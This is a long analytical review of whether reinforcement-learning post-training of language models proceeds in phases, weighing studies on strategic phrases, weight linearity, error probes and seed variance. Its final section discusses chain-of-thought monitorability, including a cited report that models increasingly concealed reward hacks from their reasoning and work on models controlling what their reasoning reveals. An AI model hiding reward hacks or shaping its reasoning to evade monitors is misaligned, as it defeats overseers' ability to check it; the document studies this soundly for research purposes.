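No other group appears to have repeated these measurements. Studies of models' internals during training mostly find steady change, which can still produce stages in behaviour. The internal evidence is therefore more useful for understanding what the phases are than for deciding whether they exist.

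### Exceptions in the original study

| Starting model | When strategic phrases became more varied | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and MiMO-VL-Instruct (vision-language models) | almost at once | strong models learn the public datasets quickly |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | almost at once | it already had solid routine skills |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | almost at once | none specific to this model |
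| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | never | early training on routine steps narrowed its strategies too soon |

In the first four models, accuracy rose quickly alongside semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B-Base, confidence in routine steps grew, then accuracy stalled and eventually fell. Wang and colleagues did not test their explanations for these results, which they call conjectures for the vision-language models and Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a hypothesis for Llama.

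The explanation for Qwen3-4B-Instruct fits the bottleneck model described earlier but is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. The paper counts formatting as execution, and the same passage suggests that such models first need to adapt to the format, so a short execution phase should still appear. The explanation for the vision-language models is weaker, because easy datasets would speed up both phases, yet only the first is missing.

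The two Llama models are the most informative pair to compare because they derive from the same pretrained weights. DeepSeek built the distilled model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Base on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had helped to produce. Only one of the two models varied its strategic phrases, and it did so from the start. What a model has learned just before reinforcement learning therefore seems to matter more than its family or size.

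The hypothesis about the base model is incomplete, because confidence in routine steps also rose sharply in the Qwen base models, yet their strategic phrases still became more varied. Some other factor must make Llama more prone to narrowing, and the paper doesn't identify it. Wang and colleagues also stopped runs whose accuracy kept falling, so they could have missed a late recovery. Confusingly, the paper's main text describes a Llama model whose semantic entropy does eventually turn upward. This may be the instruction-tuned version, which the benchmark results use.

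These explanations make the phase account hard to refute, because a model that skips execution can be described as already skilled, and one that never reaches planning as having narrowed too early. The account would be easier to test if researchers predicted before training how long each model's execution phase would last. They could base the prediction on how often the starting model gets a single routine step right.

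### Replications and other tasks

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* reports the nearest independent result, a shift from single moves to shortcuts, and presents it as an analogue of the changes in language models. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a second group, Hu and colleagues, found a two-stage pattern in which models quickly acquire fragments of skill and then slowly build the links between them. That is a related claim, but it doesn't repeat the count of strategic phrases.

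*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) supports the division of tokens, but not the order in time. It groups tokens by how their entropy changes during training without an answer key. The same three groups appeared in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and in the distilled Llama: low-entropy "execution" tokens, medium-entropy "logic" tokens and high-entropy "thinking" tokens. The paper calls these groups phases, but all three are present throughout a run.

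No one seems to have tested the execution-to-planning sequence in programming or tool use, both of which Wang and colleagues list as future work. Studies of tool use show that the formatting phase is less regular than it appears in the mathematics runs. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to call tools while answering questions about videos, Qwen2.5-VL's format score stayed near 0.85 throughout. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 0.13 to only 0.41 in 520 steps, so any formatting phase it had was still unfinished at the end.

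*WinDOM* (2026) describes a more complete failure in a 2-billion-parameter model that had to locate items on a computer screen. When the researchers applied GRPO without first fine-tuning the model on examples, unreadable answers dominated the early rewards and accuracy never exceeded 30%. A model can evidently get stuck in the first phase as well as in the second.

Rising accuracy is also weak evidence of how a model solves problems. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares two training methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Training accuracy rose with both, but one model kept using its tools while the other increasingly answered without them. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that changing the reward or removing access to tools affected tool use differently depending on the starting model.

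### Repeated runs

Wang and colleagues do not report repeating any runs with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the problems and the sampling of attempts. Each exception in the table could therefore be due to the model or to chance in a single run.

Other studies give some idea of how much runs vary. *QLPO* (2026) repeated GRPO training with three seeds on two models and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

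| Starting model | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.7% ± 0.5 | 9,256 ± 1,076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.0% ± 0.7 | 2,095 ± 245 |

Across three seeds, the standard deviation of response length was about 12% of its mean on both models, while that of accuracy was less than 2%. Phase boundaries located from response length are therefore probably less repeatable than those located from accuracy. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the difference is large.

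Final accuracy was also stable in *WinDOM*, where three GRPO runs from the same fine-tuned model finished within 0.9 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that results from training runs differing only in seed varied about twice as much as expected from the usual error bar, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

All these figures are for models at the end of training. None shows how much the timing of a phase boundary varies between seeds, which is the number most needed to support a claim about phases.

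### Straight lines in weights and outputs

The broadest evidence of steady change comes from *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, which covers 12 RLVR set-ups with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each weight that changed, the researchers fitted a straight line to its values at successive checkpoints against the training step, then calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

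The researchers analyzed outputs in a similar way. The untrained model wrote 64 solutions to each of a set of AIME 2024 problems. At every checkpoint, the researchers calculated the log-probability of each token in these same solutions, given the text before it, then fitted a line to each token's values. Because the texts stayed the same, changes in the values came from changes in the model, not from differences in what it wrote.

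| Starting model and training | Median R², weights | Median R², tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 0.862 | 0.835 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GRPO | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GRPO | 0.757 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B without prior fine-tuning, GRPO | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.426 | 0.344 |

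The fits cover whole runs. In the main run, on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reported comparisons extend to step 1,200. A random walk has an average R² of about 0.44 against time. The weights have an R² close to that under supervised fine-tuning and well above it under RLVR.

#### What an R² of 0.8 can hide

A high R² doesn't rule out a phase boundary. Suppose a weight rises at a constant rate until some point in the run and then stops completely. With many evenly spaced checkpoints and no noise, a single straight line through the whole run gives these values:

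| Point at which the weight stops changing | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|
| 10% of the run | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.96 |

The R² values are the same if the order is reversed, so that a weight stays still at first and moves only later. A weight that learned for half the run and then stopped would therefore look as linear as the typical weight in the study. A very early or very late burst of change would give a low R². The results allow for some of these bursts too, because between 26% and 40% of tokens, depending on the set-up, fell below 0.7. The layers that normalise activity within the network were also consistently less linear. The researchers suggest that these layers settle early in training, as a weight involved only in an early phase would.

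The choice of models also matters because most had already learned to reason from another model's solutions, so any formatting and execution phases may have ended before the first checkpoint. The tokens that changed most, and most steadily, included "wait", "but" and "therefore", while many tokens in calculations barely changed. This pattern resembles that of the models in which Wang and colleagues found no execution phase. However, "alternatively", which is on their list of strategic phrases, became steadily less likely, so not all planning language became more common.

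Qwen3-8B is the most useful case because it started without fine-tuning and should have had the most to learn about format and routine steps. Its weights changed more linearly during training than those of any other model in the study. The study doesn't break its tokens down into formatting, calculation and planning, which would show whether the three groups moved at the same time.

#### Predicting later checkpoints

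If training follows a line, two early checkpoints should predict later ones. For weights W at steps t₀ and t₁, the prediction for a later step t is

W(t) = W(t₀) + (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀) × [W(t₁) − W(t₀)]

The researchers extrapolated from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 to build models for later steps without further training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until about step 900 in these predicted models, then fell. The direction of change over the first 300 steps was therefore still useful at about three times that distance.

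The predictions stayed accurate longer when the researchers corrected the direction during training. In one version, they alternated 20 steps of real training with a jump equivalent to 100 steps. The model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. Including the jumps, the model had trained for the equivalent of about 1,000 steps, nearly as many as the ordinary run.

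They also extrapolated the model's scores for possible next tokens. Average accuracy over three math benchmarks and one coding benchmark was 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the straight path avoids some of the damage late in a run.

These are strong results about accuracy, but they only partly answer the question of phases, because two equally accurate models can plan differently. A more direct test would count strategic phrases in the extrapolated models' outputs. If a line through steps 0 and 300 also predicted the later rise in the variety of these phrases, planning would be a continuation of what the model was already learning at the start.

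#### Where the lines bend

The study's advice on extrapolation is to choose a first checkpoint 20% to 30% of the way through the training budget, to skip an "initial unstable phase". In a 1,200-step run, this skips at least 240 steps. In Du and colleagues' experiment, most of the growth in formatting features had happened by step 50, although it looked gradual across checkpoints. The evidence for straight lines is therefore weakest in the part of training where the formatting phase usually occurs.

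The weights also stopped following straight lines near entropy collapse, when the model becomes almost certain of every token. The researchers don't know whether the departure from straight lines or the collapse comes first. They expect a schedule of increasingly hard problems would produce several straight segments instead of one, but they haven't tested this.

They attribute the lines to RLVR's very noisy signal. A correct solution can contain bad steps and a wrong one can contain good steps, so only patterns that recur in many successes remain after averaging. To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning, and the median R² of the weights rose from 0.43 to at most 0.58. Noise therefore seems to contribute, though adding it closed less than half of the gap to RLVR.

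They also derive an approximation in which GRPO's update always points in the direction that makes the starting model's correct attempts more likely. The update's strength is √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the average success rate, so it grows from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 20% to 80%. If this held exactly, the relative push on format, routine steps and planning would stay the same throughout training. But the derivation assumes that the model stays close to its starting point and that its gradients hardly change, which is close to assuming a fixed direction.

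### Probes for reasoning errors

Bangera and Gupta looked for changes in the model's internal record of arithmetic mistakes, using the 13 OLMo-2 1B checkpoints from their accuracy tests.

1. They took grade-school math problems that the model had solved correctly.
2. They planted an error in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator or rescaling a result, and let the model write the rest.
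3. They recorded the model's internal activity at six points in each solution.
4. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the error from that activity.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Before the analysis, they chose layer 11 as the main layer and the number in the step that depends on the altered one as the main position.

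For the added-3 error, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 over all 13 checkpoints, a spread of 0.042, which is about the uncertainty in a single measurement. The spreads for the other two errors were 0.032 and 0.033. Probes in 16 of 17 layers and at all six positions also showed no change beyond noise.

Rescaled results show more of a trend than the other two kinds of error, with a reported R² of 0.345. If this refers to a straight line through the 13 checkpoints, an ordinary regression test would give a p-value of about 0.035. That would not remain significant after correcting for testing three kinds of error, and any drift would be small, but the result doesn't quite show the absence of a trend that Bangera and Gupta report.

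Bangera and Gupta also used the same method to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final-answer token but did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning tokens. The method can therefore detect the effects of training where they exist. They conclude that RLVR changed how the model produces its answer but not how it represents arithmetic errors.

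This is some evidence against a late stage in which the model gets better at recognising its own errors. It is weaker evidence about the earlier phases, because the checkpoints start at step 200 and come from a single, already instruction-tuned model. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The model could detect errors equally well throughout training and still become more likely to correct them. The experiment already sorts solutions by whether the model recovered from the planted error, so comparing the recovery rate across checkpoints would test this.

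A probe that separates early checkpoints from late ones would succeed whether the change at the answer token was gradual or sudden.

### How steady change can produce stages

A model's behaviour can change in stages even when everything inside it changes at a constant rate. Suppose each training step adds 0.05 to the log-odds of two habits, using the answer box and checking the result. The log-odds start at −1 for the box and −6 for the check.

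| Step | Uses the box | Checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 82% | 3% |
| 100 | 98% | 27% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 200 | 99.99% | 98% |

The model's use of the box levels off around step 100, just as checking starts to rise sharply. Its behaviour suggests a formatting phase followed by a planning phase, but training reinforced both habits equally throughout, and they differed only in how common they were at the start.

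*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) shows how real code-generation models respond to steady changes in their weights. The team trained models on competitive programming with rewards of different strictness. The loosest reward accepted programs that passed tests with small inputs, so slow programs could earn it, while the strictest required a program to pass every test. They then blended the weights of a model trained with a looser reward and one trained with a stricter reward in varying proportions, and also extrapolated beyond both models along the line connecting them.

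As the weights moved in a straight line from one model to the other, failures from slow programs gradually gave way to wrong answers. Far enough beyond either model on the same line, format errors rose sharply and the share of solved problems dropped. That share stayed almost level over a wide range of blends, even though 47.2% of the hard problems were solved at some points on the line and not at others.

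Zheng and colleagues repeated their training with different seeds and found the same trade-off between slow and wrong programs. But they didn't look for phases, and their results don't describe the course of a training run because they moved along a line they had chosen.

If the weights change along straight lines during training, that would count against a stronger kind of phase, in which the model stops learning one kind of thing and starts learning another. With such phases, the direction of the updates should change at the boundary. Researchers could compare the average update over, say, steps 0 to 100 with the average over steps 500 to 600, and check whether many weights bend at the same step. A moderate bend in each weight would hardly lower the R² of its linear fit, but thousands of bends at one step would be good evidence of a boundary. If the bends were scattered over the run, or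 the direction never changed, the phases would be a pattern in the model's behaviour with no matching change in what it was learning.

### What would establish a phase

A convincing claim that a run passes through phases would meet four conditions.

- The researchers choose the rule for locating the boundary before they see the curve. One such rule would place the end of the formatting phase at the first checkpoint where format compliance reaches 95% of its final value. Without a rule, it is easy to find a bend in any noisy curve.
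- The same order appears with several seeds. If two boundaries were equally likely to come in either order, three runs would agree on the expected order 12.5% of the time by chance, and five runs about 3% of the time.
- The unsmoothed values show the change. Smoothing can turn a sudden jump into a slow climb and random noise into gentle waves.
- A measure that played no part in defining the phase changes as well, on problems outside the training set. If format compliance defines the first phase, lenient accuracy on new problems could show whether problem solving improves later.

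Wang and colleagues come closest to meeting the last condition, because they plot validation accuracy beside their measures of execution and planning. But they identified the phases after seeing the curves, and they report one run per model.

A medical study shows how easily a reward curve can be divided into phases. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about the heart. Another model judged each answer against a list of criteria, so the rewards were less strictly verifiable than in mathematics. A supplementary note divides the 1,000 training steps into exploration (steps 0 to 100), rapid improvement (100 to 500) and a plateau (500 to 1,000). The main text, however, describes the reward curves from the same training as showing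 "steady improvement".

The learning rate could explain the three phases more simply. It rose from zero for the first 10% of the run, which ended at step 100, and then fell linearly towards zero.

| Named phase | Steps | Average learning rate, as a share of its peak | Share of the run's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0–100 | 50% | 10% |
| Rapid improvement | 100–500 | 78% | 62% |
| Plateau | 500–1,000 | 28% | 28% |

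A model that improved in exact proportion to the learning rate would start slowly, speed up around step 100 and slow down in the second half. The curves are also too noisy to place a boundary between phases with much confidence. Each step used six answers to a single question, so the reward depended heavily on which question came up. The published curve smooths this noise with a moving average that takes about 58 steps to show 90% of a sudden jump.

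Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the plateau to gains coming only from harder questions with more criteria, though one can't confirm this from the curve. Training did raise accuracy on 500 unseen questions from 36.2% to 50.2% with the better of their two rewards. They saved a checkpoint every ten steps. Testing those checkpoints on the unseen questions, and repeating the run with a constant learning rate, would show whether any of the three phases is real.

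## What the phases imply for stopping, rewarding and monitoring a run

Engineers have to decide when to end a run, what to reward and how far to trust the model's written reasoning, usually while the run is still going. All three decisions depend on what the model is learning at the time, which the reward curve alone doesn't show.

### When to stop

When a reward curve levels off early, the model may have learned little more than the format. The curve is most misleading when format earns its own reward. Suppose format and accuracy have equal weight, and in the first 60 steps format compliance rises from 20% to 98% and accuracy from 30% to 32%. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.30. If accuracy then climbs to 40% over the next 500 steps, the reward reaches only 1.38. Those 500 steps look flat on a graph of the whole run, even though four fifths of the improvement in accuracy happens during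 them.

Several measures can help to show why a curve is flat.

| Reading | What the flat curve may mean |
|---|---|
| Lenient accuracy on a fixed set of problems is still rising | The model has finished learning the format and is slowly getting better at solving problems |
| In most groups, all attempts succeed or all fail | The problems no longer provide a signal, so different ones may help more than extra steps |
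| Many attempts reach the response limit | The limit is holding accuracy down |
| The learning rate is close to zero | The schedule has ended the learning |
| Lenient accuracy is flat at every difficulty level and pass@256 is falling | More training is likely to cost more than it gains |

Slow gains are easy to miss. In the longer *JustRL* run, accuracy rose by only about 2 points per 500 steps on average. On a test of 500 problems with one attempt each, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints can be as high as 3 points when accuracy is near 40%, so two tests 500 steps apart could easily show no gain. With 16 attempts per problem, the error from sampling falls below 1 point. Extrapolating the weights from two earlier checkpoints takes little compute and may also preview the effect of more training.

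It is sometimes better to stop a run before accuracy levels off. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' study of overtraining, the last 15 of 20 passes through the problems barely raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 further. An earlier checkpoint is therefore better for anyone who plans to sample many answers and pick out the correct one with a checker. *Tina*'s best checkpoint came near the turn in its format reward, but those scores are too noisy to support a stopping rule.

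### When to reward individual steps

A flat accuracy curve may also reflect the choice of reward. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied questions that a model has to answer from supplied documents. It calls a step faithful if the documents support every claim in it or the claims follow logically from the documents. In its hand-labelled test set, built from hard cases, 49.5% of the solutions with an unfaithful step still reached the right answer. Rewarding only the answer would reinforce those steps.

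In one experiment, two runs trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 2,000 steps, each with a different reward. The first reward scored the answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the reference answer and subtracted 1 if the solution lacked a reasoning step or a final answer. The second reward was the same, plus the share of reasoning steps that another model judged faithful. The answer scores of both runs rose together for about 400 training steps. The first run then levelled off at 0.62 to 0.64, while the second reached 0.65 to 0.66 and stayed 0.01 to 0.02 ahead.

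Pham and colleagues conclude that the answer reward had been exhausted and that step-level reward is more valuable late in training. The first plateau was clearly not the model's limit, because the same model improved further with a different reward. The conclusion about timing is much less secure. The step reward was present from the beginning, so the late lead could be a delayed effect of better habits the model learned in the first 400 steps.

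The step reward may have had an effect early on even though the curves match. The curves track only answers, so the steps may have been improving all along. GRPO also rescales the total reward within each group, so adding a second component usually reduces the influence of the answer score. An early benefit from better steps could have offset this and left the curves matching.

Another reason for caution is that the paper reports only one run per reward, so a lead of 1 to 2 points could partly be chance. On the final tests, the step reward raised the 4-billion-parameter model's answer scores by 2.1 points on logic questions and 1.4 points on questions that combine facts from several passages. But it raised the share of faithful steps by only 1.0 point according to one judge model and 0.6 according to another, so more faithful reasoning may not explain the better answers. Faithfulness rose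 far more in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, by 11.0 and 9.3 points, but the timing curve covers only the 4-billion-parameter model. One of the judges also helped label the reward model's training data, so its scores aren't an independent check.

If anything, the timing fits poorly with the usual sequence of phases, in which execution comes before planning. Reading a document correctly and drawing a valid inference from it are closer to execution than to planning, so rewarding them should help most at the start.

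Four runs would test the timing: one with the step reward throughout, one without it, one with it only for the first 400 training steps, and one with it only after that. If the late-only run did as well as the full one, engineers could skip judging individual steps during the first fifth of training. For now, using the step reward from the start is safer, since it didn't slow the early rise in answer scores. HICRA, which gives planning tokens extra weight, needs the same kind of test.

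A step reward also needs monitoring for padding. A solution with three faithful steps out of four scores 0.75. If the model adds four sentences that only repeat the documents, the score rises to 0.875 even though the unfaithful step is still there.

### Whether the written reasoning stays informative

Many developers try to find out why a model gave an answer by reading its reasoning or having another model read it. Monitorability is how well this works. It can change during a run even though the reward doesn't measure it, so it matters when choosing a checkpoint.

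Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked monitorability through 800 steps of GRPO. They trained two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, on mathematics, code, science or instruction-following problems, and on two mixtures of them. Instruction-following problems require a response to meet constraints that a program can check.

#### The measure

The researchers add a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. A monitor, here another language model, then reads the response and decides whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is a version of g-mean², a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*:

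g-mean² = detection rate × √(C₀ × C₁)

C₀ is the share of no-hint attempts that the monitor correctly clears. C₁ is the same share for attempts in which the model saw the hint but didn't give the hinted answer.

The detection rate needs a correction because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer by mistake, without being influenced by the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 10% of attempts without the hint and 50% with it. The hint then accounts for about (50 − 10)/50 = 80% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 40% of all hinted answers, the detection rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With C₀ = 1 and C₁ = 0.81, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

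#### Early and late gains

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju split the run at step 300. These are the changes in the score, averaged over both models and several sets of test questions.

| Training problems | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
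| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Averaged over the six rows, the score rose by 0.12 in the first 300 steps and by 0.03 in the next 500.

The way the changes were calculated exaggerates this contrast. The early figure is the highest score at any checkpoint up to step 300, minus the starting score, and the late figure is the change from that peak. If the true score never changed but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of six early checkpoints would be about 0.04 above the start on average, and a typical later checkpoint would be 0.04 below that peak. Most of the early gains are too large to explain this way, but random error could explain the late loss on mathematics.

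The set of scored questions can also change during the run, because the measure skips any question on which the hint has no effect. If training makes some kinds of hint stop affecting the model's answers, questions with those hints drop out and the average changes, even if the model acknowledges the other hints as often as before.

The researchers chose to split the run at step 300 and didn't track format compliance or strategic phrases, so the split doesn't show that monitorability follows the format, execution and planning phases. Both models had also learned to write long reasoning before the run. The closest link is with the early fall in token entropy, since checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher monitorability, with a correlation of −0.82 for the smaller model on one set of medical questions. The early gain in monitorability may therefore come from the model settling on a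 few regular ways of reasoning that are easier to read.

Monitorability rose with attention from the reasoning and answer to the prompt, and fell with attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model could therefore mention the hint more often without its reasoning having more influence on its answer. To test this, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju altered the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. On Qwen3-4B, this test agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks, but agreement varied more on the smaller model.

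#### Settings that change monitorability

Training settings also affect monitorability. In separate 400-step runs of the smaller model on mathematics, the average monitorability score was 0.36 with a response limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192. It was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. A late fall in monitorability may therefore come from a scheduled change in the response limit or problem difficulty.

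A plateau in monitorability isn't necessarily final either. After 600 steps on everything except instruction-following, another 600 steps on instruction-following alone raised the peak score to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 in 800-step runs without instruction-following. Training for 1,200 steps in total gives the two-stage runs some advantage in this comparison, but the gains are large.

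Another cause to rule out is a reward that depends on the reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a Google safety report on a small training run of this kind. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task properly) that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with that dependence removed, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewarding the wrong goal can also reduce monitorability. The damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that an extra training stage improved monitorability in three models that had lost some of it.

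#### OpenAI's account

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study for OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic and expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. They use two indirect measures. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, the model's ability to shape its written reasoning on request, which it might also use to hide something. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

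According to both studies, a model's improvement at its tasks doesn't guarantee that its reasoning stays informative. Their findings on reinforcement learning seem to conflict, since it raised monitorability in most of the 800-step runs but can increase controllability in OpenAI's account. Both can be true because one study measures whether a model reveals a hint and the other measures whether it could control what it reveals. A model might become more open in ordinary use and more capable of concealment at the same time. OpenAI's summary describes the overall effect of reinforcement learning without separating early steps from late ones, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the split at step 300.

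The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability isn't settled. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026) reported that controllability falls with more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI described the low controllability of models at the time as good news for monitoring. Controllability also doesn't reliably predict monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depended on the task and the test. Some of the risk exists before the run begins, because better pretrained models can do more without writing down their reasoning, as draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

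Testing monitorability at regular checkpoints is therefore safer than assuming that an early gain will last. The tests should use the same questions, hints and monitor each time.

### Reading a run log

This invented log describes a math run with no separate format reward. Engineers tested each checkpoint on the same 500 problems, with one attempt per problem and the response length limit used at that point in the run.

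| Measure | Start | Step 60 | Step 400 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 8% | 37% | 51% | 59% |
| Lenient accuracy | 36% | 38% | 52% | 60% |
| Finished attempts in the required format | 22% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy on one-step exercises | 94.5% | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Semantic entropy (bits) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Attempts that ran out of tokens | 12% | 11% | 12% | 2% |
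| Response limit (tokens) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Monitorability (g-mean²) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

By step 60, the model has mainly learned the answer format, since strict accuracy has risen by 29 points and lenient accuracy by only 2. Alternatively, the lenient grader may be faulty. If it gave the untrained model credit for numbers just because they came last, the starting score is too high and hides a real gain in problem solving. Reading fifty of the answers it credited would probably settle the question. Strict accuracy is about to rise more slowly, at 0.04 points per step instead of 0.48. This will look like a plateau, but it would be a bad time to stop the run.

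By training step 400, the main change is in execution. Accuracy on one-step exercises has risen from 95% to 98%. If a typical solution has ten routine steps, that improvement should multiply accuracy by (0.98/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.37, which would take lenient accuracy from 38% to 52%, as observed. However, switching from a ten-step method to a four-step one would have produced the same rise without making any step more reliable. Counting the steps in a sample of solutions from both checkpoints would show whether the model had switched.

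The engineers doubled the response limit at step 800, which could explain why step 1,000 looks like a planning phase. By then, one-step accuracy has barely moved, strategic phrases are more varied, and lenient accuracy is up by 8 points. Better routine steps account for about 1 of the 8 points. Ten percent of attempts now finish but would have run out of tokens under the old limit, and if half of those are right, they account for another 5. The remaining 2 points are within the noise of a 500-problem test. Longer answers could also explain the more varied phrases, and the longer limit may have contributed to the fall in monitorability.

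The check that needs the least compute is to retest the step-400 checkpoint with a 4,000-token limit. If it scores about 60% and its phrases are just as varied, the apparent planning phase came from the change in the limit. If it stays near 52%, the model has learned something since step 400. The engineers would then need to continue training a copy from step 800 with the old limit to find out whether it would have learned the same thing without the change.
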